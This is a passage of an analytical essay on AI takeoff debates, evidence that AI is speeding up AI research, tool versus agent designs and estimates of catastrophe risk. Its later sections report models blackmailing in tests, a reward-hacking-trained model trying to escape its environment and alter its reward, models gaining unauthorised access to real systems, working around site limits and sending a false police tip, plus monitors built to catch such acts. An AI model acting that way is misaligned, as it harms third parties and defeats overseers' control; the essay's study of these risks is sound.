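If *k* is below 1, the AI keeps improving, but each doubling takes longer than the last. If *k* equals 1, every doubling takes about seven years. If *k* is above 1, each doubling is shorter than the last, and the formula reaches infinity on a definite date.

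Nothing real becomes infinite, so in the last case the model must break down at some point before year 20, because the AI will run short of chips, electricity, data or time to run experiments. It matters a great deal whether that happens at twice human ability or at a thousand times. The dispute about takeoff is largely about *k* and how capable the AI is when its growth slows.

Smooth progress so far is weak evidence against a later explosion, because the three curves are still close together after five years. They stand at 1.56, 1.65 and 1.78, and anyone measuring intelligence with an error of 10 per cent would struggle to say which one they were on.

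A *k* below 1 doesn't guarantee safety either, because *c* also matters. If *k* is 0.5 and *c* is 10 a year, intelligence rises 36-fold in the first year. People would find that hard to supervise, even though the proportional growth rate is falling.

### Hanson against Yudkowsky

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about takeoff on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, by Dai and Crowley, also lists a live debate at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in June 2011 and another Hanson post in 2014. "Foom" was the nickname for a sudden leap by one AI.

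Hanson began with economic history. By his estimates, the human economy doubled roughly every 250,000 years when people lived by hunting and gathering, every 1,000 years once they farmed, and every 15 years after the industrial revolution. Each change made growth about 65 to 250 times faster. Another change on that scale would make the economy double every three weeks to three months.

Hanson expected very fast change, but he doubted that a single project could keep the gains to itself. Farming and industry spread as neighbours copied them, and no single village or factory came to control the world. A firm that tries to make everything itself usually falls behind firms that buy parts, sell products and hire each other's staff. Hanson also thought that intelligence consists mostly of a huge number of separate pieces of knowledge, which take a long time to gather and which many projects can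 share.

One of his examples was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, who in the 1960s set out to build computer tools that would help his team build still better tools. Many of the tools were excellent, but this kind of self-improving loop didn't put Engelbart's laboratory far ahead of the rest of the economy. Yudkowsky replied that the loop was too weak because better tools didn't improve the brains of the people using them, whereas an AI that improved its own thinking would get better at inventing further improvements.

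Yudkowsky's main evidence was the evolution of human intelligence. Human brains are only three or four times the size of chimpanzee brains and have much the same structure, yet humans achieve far more. Natural selection produced this difference in a few million years, without foresight. Yudkowsky inferred that better brains kept producing better results beyond the chimpanzee's level, and he saw no reason why this should stop at ours. He also argued that insights build on each other, since one discovery can make several others possible. He compared an AI at the threshold of self-sustaining improvement to Enrico Fermi's 1942 nuclear pile. The pile's chain reaction died out until each fission caused, on average, slightly more than one other, at which point the reaction grew.

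The evidence from evolution is weaker than it first looks. Hanson credited much of the human advantage to culture, which let people pass on what they learned and so depended on many minds sharing knowledge. The evidence also covers only the returns between chimpanzees and humans, and *k* could be quite different at higher levels of intelligence. Hanson's historical evidence has a similar gap, because every economy he counted ran on human brains, which hardly changed from one era to the next.

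Hanson and Yudkowsky were sometimes answering different questions. Hanson's strongest points are about whether one AI would get far ahead of all the others, and Yudkowsky's are about how fast the best AI would improve. Both affect whether people can correct a mistake. If many AIs are at about the same level, others may be able to restrain one that goes wrong, unless they share its flaw. But change can still be too fast for human institutions to respond. If the economy doubled every month, a law that took a year to pass would take effect in an economy 4,096 times larger than when it was proposed.

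Goertzel took a position between them. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, he granted that a hard takeoff was possible and said he couldn't confidently estimate the odds. He thought it very unlikely before an AGI had obviously shown the general intelligence of a highly intelligent human, and he expected progress to that point to be somewhat gradual. People would therefore have early systems to study and a visible warning. Progress after that point could still be very fast, so his view is compatible with the curve for *k* = 1.5.

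Other sceptics included a panel of AI researchers convened by their professional association, the AAAI, and a writer at Econlib (2013), who agreed with Hanson that superintelligence would arrive gradually and in many places if it arrived at all. The Econlib writer complained that observation is a better way to learn about the world than imagination, but in 2008 there was very little to observe.

### How much AI now speeds up AI research

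AI companies now use their models to build the next ones. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, because its model Claude wrote much of it. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Code that runs may still be unwanted. METR's *Notes* report that maintainers of software projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the automated tests in one popular benchmark.

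METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, then spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic. It found that scores on the company's internal version of an index combining many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not explain this. It attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, but allowed that other causes mattered more in late 2025.

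These numbers deserve some caution. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. According to the redaction notice in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic withheld most of the evidence METR found most informative. Readers can partly check the rise in scores, but they have to rely on METR's judgement for how much of it is due to AI.

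Anthropic's staff reported a far larger effect on their own work. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that those using the best internal model put their productivity at about 12 times normal, on average. Such estimates can be badly wrong. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers thought AI had made them 20 per cent faster when it had made them 19 per cent slower. The tools have improved a great deal since, but nobody has shown that people have become better at judging how much they help.

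A second line of evidence comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. Developers measure its predictions by loss, or log-perplexity, which is lower when the predictions are better. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, reports losses on the company's own code of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a later model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. OpenAI thinks a similar rapid series of discoveries about pretraining itself is conceivable as soon as 2027.

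In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data on 13 models. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

The sevenfold figure does not show that AI is now improving seven times as fast, because the comparison is with a period when pretraining barely improved. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had similar losses. Models still became much more capable during that period through reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for successful answers. For example, GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability (Lorica 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). The philosopher Toby Ord has also worried that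 the bend in the curve is an artefact of measurement.

The bend also doesn't show that AI caused the acceleration. OpenAI credits most of it to long-term research and investment in computing power and a smaller part to automation, although AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models. An earlier acceleration probably had other causes too. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* dates it to the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and finds no acceleration on one of its four measures.

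The best evidence for a feedback loop is therefore METR's, which comes from one company and covers tasks with clear answers. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* objects that real work is messier. Using figures from OpenAI and Google, it argues that their models manage much shorter tasks inside those companies than benchmarks suggest. It also argues that the length of task models can reliably complete at OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than forecasters had expected. The article contains little or no data from Anthropic, which hasn't released comparable figures, so it doesn't refute METR's finding, but it is a good reason not to assume that a doubling on benchmarks carries over to all other work.

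### Computing power, experiments and data

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* how researchers could be ten times as productive even though progress has only doubled.

A model's capability depends on training compute and on how efficiently the developers' methods use it. Suppose growth in compute and better methods used to contribute equally to progress. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast for progress to go twice as fast. Discovering better methods requires researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In Cotra's simple model these matter about equally, so the rate of discovery rises with the square root of the researchers' work, and tripling that rate takes nine times as much work. Discoveries also get harder as the easy ones run out, which raises her estimate to roughly ten times as much.

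Cotra concludes that naively extrapolating the compounding acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year. But her calculation also shows how much of the extra work is already lost to the need for experiments and to harder problems. Whether growth explodes depends on how those losses compare with the gains from smarter AI.

In the growth model, suppose a smarter AI multiplies the proportional rate of improvement by *I*^*a*, while the increasing difficulty of further discoveries divides it by *I*^*b*. Then *k* = 1 + *a* − *b*. As an illustration, let *b* be 0.7. If research needed only thinking, *a* might be 1, which would make *k* 1.3, and growth would explode. If experiments matter as much as thinking and the supply of chips is fixed, *a* falls to 0.5 and *k* to 0.8, so growth does not explode.

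How fast AI could improve itself depends crucially on how far thinking can substitute for experiments, which nobody has measured well. In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated this from data on four leading AI companies between 2014 and 2024, and two versions of their model gave opposite answers. In one, research work and computing power were good substitutes, which makes an intelligence explosion more likely. In the other, which allowed for the growing size of the experiments needed at the frontier, each was of little use without more of the other.

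In a direct test in July 2026, AI models improved AI training less than people probably would have on the same budget. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR gave six models up to $10,000 each to speed up the training of a small language model, which volunteers had already cut from about 45 minutes to under two. GPT-5.5 and Opus-4.8 made it about 1 and 1.5 per cent faster, while GPT-5 and Opus-4.1 achieved nothing that held up. METR estimated that people spend around $2,500 for each 1 per cent, so $10,000 of human work would have made it about 4 per cent faster. METR considers that figure very uncertain, and companies have released better models since, but the test did involve the sort of work that a feedback loop needs.

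The need for better data could also limit how fast an AI improves itself. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the published methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If most gains come from data, an AI would gain less from inventing better designs, though it can also select, clean and write training data. The experiments used less than a millionth of the computing power that goes into training a leading model, so the balance may be different at full scale.

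METR saw no evidence at Anthropic of a bottleneck in computing power, experiments, data or new methods that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but it acknowledged that its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes these findings. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, another name for the feedback loop. OpenAI's analogy with mathematics is also inconclusive, because a mathematician can check a proof without running an experiment, while OpenAI acknowledges that deep learning research relies more on experiments.

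### How the predictions have fared

Hanson's prediction about the number of projects has held up well. Several companies are close together at the front, and they learn from one another. When OpenAI published its losses, Microsoft measured one of its own models on the same data and got a loss of 0.819, close to that of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But companies also withhold information, and Anthropic described its redactions of METR's report as a way to avoid helping other developers. A company that keeps its best model private and uses it to speed up its own research has the kind of advantage Yudkowsky worried about, though so far that advantage looks like a matter of months.

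Hanson was less accurate about how AI would arrive. He expected detailed copies of human brains to come first, and in the debate he spoke up for Cyc, a project whose staff typed in common-sense knowledge by hand. Language models are neither brain copies nor hand-entered knowledge. Their success supports his view that accumulated knowledge is important, but they acquired that knowledge from text with a fairly simple general method, which is closer to what Yudkowsky had in mind.

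Yudkowsky's picture of the early stages was also wrong. He imagined a programme built on deep insights that would rewrite its own code. Progress has instead come from huge datasets and expensive computers, at companies with thousands of staff. He has since conceded that deep learning advanced faster and more broadly than he had argued to Hanson. He was more accurate about returns to intelligence. A fall in loss from 0.91 to 0.76 is modest, yet it separates GPT-4 from a model that resolves open questions in mathematics, and nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which loss.

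Goertzel's prediction of a gradual approach has held up best. People have watched language models improve for years, and human researchers still control the process at Anthropic. But the approach has been less visible than he expected. METR's estimate depends on three internal models that were better than any the public had seen, and much of what METR learned about them remains secret.

None of this tests the central disagreement, which is about what happens once AI is clearly better than the best human researchers. Yudkowsky made his most confident prediction about an AI well above the level of the mathematician John von Neumann, and he was less sure about less capable AI. All three men could have expected, at this stage, a loop in which AI assists people and roughly doubles the pace. I. J. Good's machine, which designs its successor alone, doesn't exist yet. If *k* is above 1, the evidence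 that would convince a sceptic may come only when there is little time left to act on it.

80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* points out that each faster round leaves less time to check a model before it helps to build the next. Two of Chalmers's defeaters, disinclination and active prevention, are now company policy. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Anthropic has postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks and will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to build another. The article objects that no outsider can verify either promise. OpenAI has proposed that all developers stop at agreed levels of loss until they can monitor their models better. Writing on behalf of Anthropic, Kaplan (2026) agrees in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that companies must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight,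 but warns that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. A company could stay within such a limit and still make its models much more capable.

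## Could cautious engineering or a question-answering machine remove the danger?

Either of two proposals might make the threat manageable, even if advanced AI could have bad goals and improve quickly. In 2010, Goertzel suggested learning from existing AI systems before building more advanced ones, as an alternative to proving an AI safe in advance. A company takes much the same approach when it waits before training its next model, hoping to learn something useful from the current one. Karnofsky suggested building a machine that answers questions and leaves people to act on the answers.

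### Learning from artificial toddlers

In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, Goertzel proposed that researchers begin by building early systems, such as artificial toddlers, video game characters, robot butlers and assistants for scientists. They would study both the ethics and the thinking of these systems, and work towards a solid theory of both. Humanity would then decide together what to do next, such as building a superhuman AI, pausing because of the risks, or building an "AGI Nanny" to stop AI and other technologies from going wrong.

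Goertzel preferred experiments because he doubted that anyone could produce a useful proof of safety. A proof about a program describes an ideal mathematical machine, but a real computer obeys the laws of physics, which physicists sometimes revise. A proof also needs an exact statement of the goal, and nobody knows how to turn the everyday meaning of "safe" or "friendly" into one. Even then, he suspected that any AGI running on a realistic amount of computing power would be partly unpredictable. He had sketched a design called GOLEM that he saw as a possible path to provable safety, but it would need far too much computing power to be practical.

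In a post on Less Wrong, Karnofsky (2012) imagined that SIAI had built an AI it believed to be Friendly, and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument. He put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90 per cent if SIAI then released the AI. He quoted a comment by Wei Dai, who pointed out that cryptographers have had decades of practice at proving their systems secure and still make mistakes, sometimes by proving the wrong thing.

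Yudkowsky replied that a proof could show that an AI's goals would stay the same while it rewrote itself, but that he had never expected one to guarantee safety. He thought choosing the right goals was the harder job. He also asked how Karnofsky could know in advance that so many careful people would miss something, since human values are complicated but not infinitely so. That is a fair challenge to Karnofsky's figure of 90 per cent, for which he admitted he had no tight argument. But Yudkowsky's defence of proofs is hard to apply to language models, because nobody writes down the models' goals in a form that a proof could use.

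The main objection to Goertzel's plan is that an early system might take off, preventing anyone from reaching the later steps. Goertzel raised this himself but dismissed it because he expected clear warning before any hard takeoff. Yudkowsky didn't oppose trial and error in general, and wrote that he would be pretty relaxed if humanity had two hundred years to solve the problem and no penalty for guessing wrong.

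Suppose developers build 50 generations of AI, and each has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster that nobody can undo. The chance of at least one disaster is then 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40 per cent. If developers instead learn enough from each generation to halve the risk from the next, the total stays below 2 per cent however many generations they build. Goertzel's plan works if developers' understanding grows faster than the danger, but more capable systems may also be harder to control, and then the risk could rise despite everything developers learn.

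### Karnofsky's two-line program

In May 2011, Karnofsky phoned Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who had helped create Skype and who put the chance of people dying in an AGI disaster at 10 per cent or more. They went on arguing by email for six weeks and published the whole exchange as *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011).

Karnofsky asked why a computer that could work out what the world would look like after each possible action shouldn't simply report the results. People call such a question-answering machine an oracle AI. Tallinn replied that finding the answer could itself be dangerous. For instance, the machine might turn the planet into computing hardware to check its work. Karnofsky pointed out that computers had overtaken people at arithmetic almost at once, without rewriting their own code or seeking more hardware. If people came to understand prediction well enough,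 they might be able to program computers to improve at it just as suddenly.

Tallinn said he hadn't considered that scenario. The next day he sent Karnofsky three possibilities:

1. The oracle can't predict the effects of changes to its own code and hardware. It is then not really more powerful than its creators, and there is no takeoff.
2. The oracle can predict those effects better than its developers can, and it makes the changes. This is the classic hard takeoff.
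3. The oracle could improve itself but doesn't.

He thought the third situation was unstable because somebody could connect the oracle to a trivial "master" program that keeps asking it what to do and then does it. In his example, the master program asks what data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere.

Karnofsky answered with a program of two lines, which in slightly simplified notation are:

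```
prediction = prediction_function(data, hypothetical_action)
print prediction
```

The program's first line calculates what would happen if somebody took a particular action, and the second displays the result. Karnofsky thought the program would count as an AGI if its prediction function were as good as a human's but ran on better hardware with more data. He compared it to Google Maps, which works out a route, shows it to the driver, and offers another if the driver doesn't like it. Google Maps doesn't drive the car unless somebody connects it to the car, and he thought doing that would be neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person.

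He agreed with Tallinn that such a machine would be enormously dangerous, because it would help its users get whatever they wanted. He expected that the first reckless person to switch one on would probably gain control of the world. His proposal therefore replaces the danger of unfriendly AI with the danger of deliberate misuse. That would be a real improvement if the user had good intentions and accepted checks from other people.

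Tallinn thought the remaining risk lay in the prediction function. He asked what would stop the machine from causing harm while it looked for the answer to an extremely hard question, such as an unsolved problem in mathematics. Karnofsky did not see the difficulty, because people estimate the consequences of actions without performing them, and he thought a computer could do the same by an ordinary calculation.

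By late June, Tallinn thought he had found the root of the disagreement. He understood Karnofsky to be at least 99 per cent confident that the first AGI would be a tool of this kind, that it would have no harmful side effects, and that nobody would use it to create a different kind of AGI. Tallinn put the probability of all three below 10 per cent based only on the number of conditions, and probably below 1 per cent after considering other evidence. Karnofsky said this wasn't exactly his position. He thought it more likely that specialised AI would make SIAI's work obsolete before anyone built an AGI. He also objected that people can restate any prediction as a long chain of conditions, and that SIAI's own scenario looked like such a chain to him.

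Karnofsky was right that we can't tell how likely each of Tallinn's three conditions is by counting them. But tool AI removes the danger only if all three hold.

### Is a tool safer than an oracle?

In a 2012 post, Karnofsky used the idea to criticize SIAI. Both a tool and an agent calculate which action would best achieve some aim. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool explains the calculation to its user. He distinguished tools from the oracles SIAI had discussed, which were either unfriendly AIs kept in a box or AIs with the goal of answering questions helpfully. A tool would have no goal of its own, and so no motive to deceive anyone. Researchers could use it to study Friendliness and to test a goal before giving it to an agent. Muehlhauser, who reviewed a draft, agreed that SIAI had not answered the point in clear writing.

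Yudkowsky replied that "explain it to the user" is a short phrase for a very hard task. Deep Blue's full reason for a chess move is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a machine recommends a DNA sequence for a protein to cure cancer, people may be unable to verify even that the protein will fold as predicted. They would have to trust the machine or ask for plans they could understand. The designers would then have to define a good explanation, and the machine would be choosing its words for their effect on the reader. Yudkowsky concluded that building a safe tool would require much the same expertise as building a Friendly agent, although he allowed that tools might be the best approach.

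A predictor can also influence what it predicts. Suppose people trust a machine to forecast how many customers will withdraw their money from a bank tomorrow. If it answers "hardly any", they stay calm, and if it answers "nearly all", they rush to the bank. Either forecast could come true because the machine made it, and rewarding the machine only for accuracy does not favor the harmless one. Tallinn had already suggested in 2011 that an oracle might have an implicit goal of making its answers true.

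Karnofsky's program doesn't necessarily have this problem. It could calculate the effects of an action while ignoring the effects of its own report, in which case it would sometimes be wrong but wouldn't manipulate anybody. Besides leaving out the command to act, though, the designers would have to avoid training it on how its published forecasts turned out.

### Why people built agents

Tallinn expected competition to push people beyond tools. A group that owned a powerful tool would be under pressure not to leave it idle between human instructions. Yudkowsky pointed out that a lot of software already acted without human approval. A car adjusts its own fuel mixture, and trading programs buy and sell shares in microseconds. People think of software as giving suggestions because they notice the programs that do.

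Karnofsky accepted that somebody might build an agent to get ahead of rivals. He replied that a programmer greedy enough to ignore ordinary caution would ignore Friendliness theory too, so the remedy was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. This was a reasonable objection to SIAI's research plan, but in making it he also conceded that someone would have to enforce the use of tool AI.

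For a while, events seemed to favour Karnofsky. The first popular chatbots mostly answered questions, and they could do a much wider range of things than many people had expected from a system that didn't act. By May 2025, however, Anthropic was introducing Claude Opus 4 as a model with advanced capabilities in "computer use" and "tool use". In this newer sense, a tool is something the AI operates, such as a search engine or a program on a computer.

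Making an agent out of a language model is fairly simple. The model writes a command, another program runs it, and the result goes back to the model, which writes the next command. This is very close to Tallinn's master program, though people use it for ordinary work such as fixing software. Companies found it tempting to connect models this way and did so without waiting until they were very confident that it was safe, though Karnofsky had expected them to wait.

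Karnofsky has since helped to assess the risks of such systems. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote, examined whether the company's models might contribute to a catastrophe through harmful actions of their own. In 2026, Anthropic considered a similar threat from Claude Mythos Preview, including the possibility that an AI with extensive access inside an organisation would alter the results of safety research. A machine that only printed predictions couldn't alter those results directly.

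Karnofsky's distinction is still useful to people who run agents. A separate program carries out an agent's commands, so operators can make that program ask for approval or refuse certain actions. Karnofsky also suggested letting a tool collect data with less human review as each step proved reliable, and operators can extend an agent's freedom in the same way. His expectation that a tool would show its reasoning openly has held up less well, because a language model's calculations consist of huge quantities of numbers. The Jerusalem Post describes an Anthropic method that translates some of these numbers into text researchers can read.

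### What experiments on real systems have taught

The early stages of Goertzel's programme are now routine. Researchers put models into invented situations, look for bad behaviour and try to explain it. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that, after its models resorted to blackmail in such tests, Anthropic came to believe they had learned the behaviour from internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself. Anthropic changed its training data and methods, and The Jerusalem Post reports that the company's models from Claude Haiku 4.5 onwards no longer resort to blackmail in the tests. Goertzel hoped researchers would find and fix faults in simulation, and here they largely did, though Anthropic still treats the wider problem as unsolved.

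Another experiment concerned reward hacking, which means earning a reward without doing the task properly. ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed the exercises it uses in reinforcement learning and found that more than 10 per cent had problems such as opportunities for reward hacking, broken tasks or wrong settings. The company then deliberately trained a model on 80 real exercises that allowed cheating. In simulations, this model tried to break out of its test environment, attack other systems and change its own reward. It had behaved much less badly before the extra training.

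This result is more useful than a general warning about bad goals because it shows developers what to look for in their training exercises. Anthropic had already frozen changes to its exercises for about a month while it reviewed them. It doesn't claim that reward hacking is the only cause of such behaviour.

Experiments on agents can harm people outside the laboratory. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise with internet access and without some of the usual safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that in nine of the 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations.

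In four other tests, evaluators told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but they had connected it to the internet by mistake. Claude gained unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a search of about 141,000 records found three of these incidents but missed the fourth, which took place in January 2026 and was found by the company in August.

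In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed more cases, from tests and from the company's everyday use of Claude, in which models took unintended actions on real websites, including federal, state and local government sites. Anthropic judged that these actions had minimal real-world impact and were much less serious than the earlier hacking incidents. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the company describes most of the behaviour as persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't finish a task.

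Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Anthropic thinks the model was inventing sample text for a form, not trying to deceive anyone. The tip went to spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable. Haiku 4.5 was one of the models that no longer resorted to blackmail in tests, but passing those tests evidently didn't mean it would behave well in a situation the researchers hadn't thought to test.

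These incidents partly support both sides. Anthropic could investigate every one and change its practices, so none was the irreversible first failure that Goertzel's critics feared. Persistence is also very different from a plan to take over, although a model that works around restrictions to finish a harmless task does fit Omohundro's argument on a small scale. The delays are more worrying. If a false police tip takes two months to notice and a break-in takes seven, learning from mistakes will work only while new generations of AI arrive slowly enough for developers to find the mistakes first.

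Anthropic has tried to shorten the delay. It cut off live web access for all its internal evaluations. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automatic monitor that looks for unexpected internet access and attempts to escape a test environment, then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. In his 2011 call with Karnofsky, Tallinn wanted researchers to develop "tripwires" much like this. Karnofsky compared such early work to designing Facebook before the internet was in use. Tallinn was right about what developers would need, but Anthropic built its monitor only after it had real agents to learn from. Tallinn also wanted a tripwire that an AGI wouldn't notice, and success against today's models doesn't show that anyone can build one.

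The later stages of Goertzel's programme are much less advanced. Researchers have many separate findings but no solid theory that predicts how a new model will behave. Competing companies, rather than humanity as a whole, mostly decide what to build next. ITmedia reports that Anthropic wants governments and developers to create a legally binding and verifiable way to control the pace of development. Goertzel expected people to have the theory before they chose whether to build a superhuman AI, but companies are building ever more capable systems without it.

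## How the probability of catastrophe has been estimated

People have estimated the probability of an AI catastrophe either by breaking the path to it into steps and multiplying their guesses about each one, or by asking many people for their opinion. They rely on guesses and opinions because they lack the kind of evidence engineers have. An engineer can estimate the chance that a bridge will collapse from the strength of its steel and the record of similar bridges, but nobody has a comparable theory of advanced AI or any record of AIs more capable than people.

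### Nielsen's three steps

The physicist Michael Nielsen published a simple calculation of the first kind in January 2011. *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?* (2011) starts from three events in an essay by the science fiction author Vernor Vinge:

- *A*: within 100 years, people build computers at least as intelligent as humans.
- *B*: those computers rapidly and repeatedly raise their own intelligence until it far exceeds ours.
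- *C*: the world changes so much that a "post-human era" begins, which Vinge called the Singularity.

Nielsen assumed that *C* requires *B* and that *B* requires *A*. The probability of *C* is then

*p*(*C*) = *p*(*C*|*B*) · *p*(*B*|*A*) · *p*(*A*)

where *p*(*B*|*A*) means the probability of *B* if *A* happens.

He asked how low a value a reasonable sceptic could give and how high a value a reasonable enthusiast could, rather than arguing for particular values. Even leading experts didn't understand well how the brain works, so he thought that anyone who put *p*(*A*) at 1 per cent or 99 per cent was claiming an insight nobody had. People are often too sure of themselves even on easy questions. In a 1960 experiment, people who said they were certain they could spell a word got it right only 80 per cent of the time.

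| | Human-level AI | Self-improvement, if human-level AI | Transformed world, if self-improvement | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widest range, low end | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2% |
| Widest range, high end | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 73% |
| Moderate range, low end | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.2% |
| Moderate range, high end | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 51% |

Nielsen mainly wanted to see whether people who call the Singularity nonsense could justify the very low probability they are implying. Even with a sceptic's numbers at every step, he got a probability of one in 500, which he thought was close to a serious possibility.

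Nielsen's *C* is a transformed world in which people might do very well, so estimating the probability of extinction requires a fourth factor, the chance that everyone dies if *C* happens. If a reader chooses 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5 for Nielsen's factors, *C* is 10 per cent likely, and a fourth factor of 0.2 makes the chance of extinction 2 per cent. One of Nielsen's commenters multiplied Nielsen's moderate range by a 1 to 50 per cent chance that the Singularity would wipe out most life on Earth, and got 0.01 to 25 per cent, a 2,500-fold spread.

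The fourth factor also contains most of what people disagree about, including what goals the AI would have and whether anyone could correct those goals in time. If this chain is the only route to extinction, the default claim requires the last three factors to multiply to more than 0.5, so each must be above 0.5.

### Problems with multiplying steps

An anonymous commenter suggested adding a step between *B* and *C*, in which the machines take an interest in the physical world instead of withdrawing into virtual ones. Nielsen answered that this would change nothing, because his estimate of *p*(*C*|*B*) already allowed for it. The commenter replied that people don't estimate that way. Someone who gives any doubtful step a probability between 0.2 and 0.9 gives two such steps a combined probability between 0.04 and 0.81, so splitting a step lowers the answer without any new evidence.

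Nielsen's mathematics was right, but so was the commenter's point about how people make such estimates. Multiplying the probabilities of a few neighbouring steps and checking whether the result is believable can catch the error. When the commenter proposed a chain of eight or nine steps, Nielsen multiplied the probabilities of those between inventing the software for a human-level AI and running it for long enough to work. The result was less than 1 per cent. He didn't think any reasonable person could believe that people would know how to build such an AI and then almost certainly fail to do it.

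Yudkowsky later called this the multiple-stage fallacy. His example in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* is the forecaster Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination, and gave him a 2 per cent chance. A 50 per cent chance of surviving each stage would give 1.6 per cent overall. Trump won the nomination, although one surprise can't show that 2 per cent was wrong.

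Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, quotes Yudkowsky's diagnosis that Silver probably failed to update his estimates at each stage. A candidate who has survived five stages is evidently stronger than the forecaster first thought, so his chances at the sixth should be higher. Similarly, someone may doubt that developers would let an AI do enormous damage, but when she estimates whether the damage would spread, she has to assume that they did and that their safeguards are worse than she expected.

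Multiplying also assumes that there is only one route to disaster. Another commenter pointed out to Nielsen that software as intelligent as a person could transform the world without improving itself, because people could copy it and run it faster. If there are several routes, the chance that at least one leads to disaster is higher than the chance that any particular one does. But *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* warns that this reasoning can also be abused. Ten independent routes at 5 per cent each give a 40 per cent chance of disaster, and an imaginative person can always raise the estimate by adding more routes.

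The objection I find in several of the comments, put in different ways, is that ignorance doesn't justify a middling probability.

One commenter complained that Nielsen's method would give a substantial probability to any number of teacups in the sky. Nielsen replied that he could justify a very low probability for a teapot orbiting Saturn, because few spacecraft have gone there and engineers would have noticed the extra weight. That works for the teapot, but a low probability doesn't always need such evidence. A detailed story needs evidence to raise its probability, because if not knowing were enough to make a story 10 per cent likely, eleven incompatible stories about the next century would add up to 110 per cent.

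### Carlsmith's six premises

A decade after Nielsen, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith made a much more detailed estimate for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks which bring power, such as hacking or military strategy, and that make plans and understand how power would help them. The forecasting company Good Judgment later put his premises to superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* gives their answers from May 2023:

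| By 2070, if all the earlier steps hold | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an acceptable cost | 65% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 90% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power as a result | 40% | 5% |
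| This loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product | 5% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three steps, which multiply to 42 per cent for them and 21 per cent for him. They differed most on whether the damage would happen and then grow out of control, two steps that multiply to 26 per cent for Carlsmith and just over 1 per cent for the superforecasters. The superforecasters therefore largely accepted that dangerous AI was coming and that safety would be hard, but expected people to contain the problem. This breakdown is more useful than the totals, one of which is 25 times the other. The final premise is partly a question of ethics, and Carlsmith saw less reason to defer to forecasters on it.

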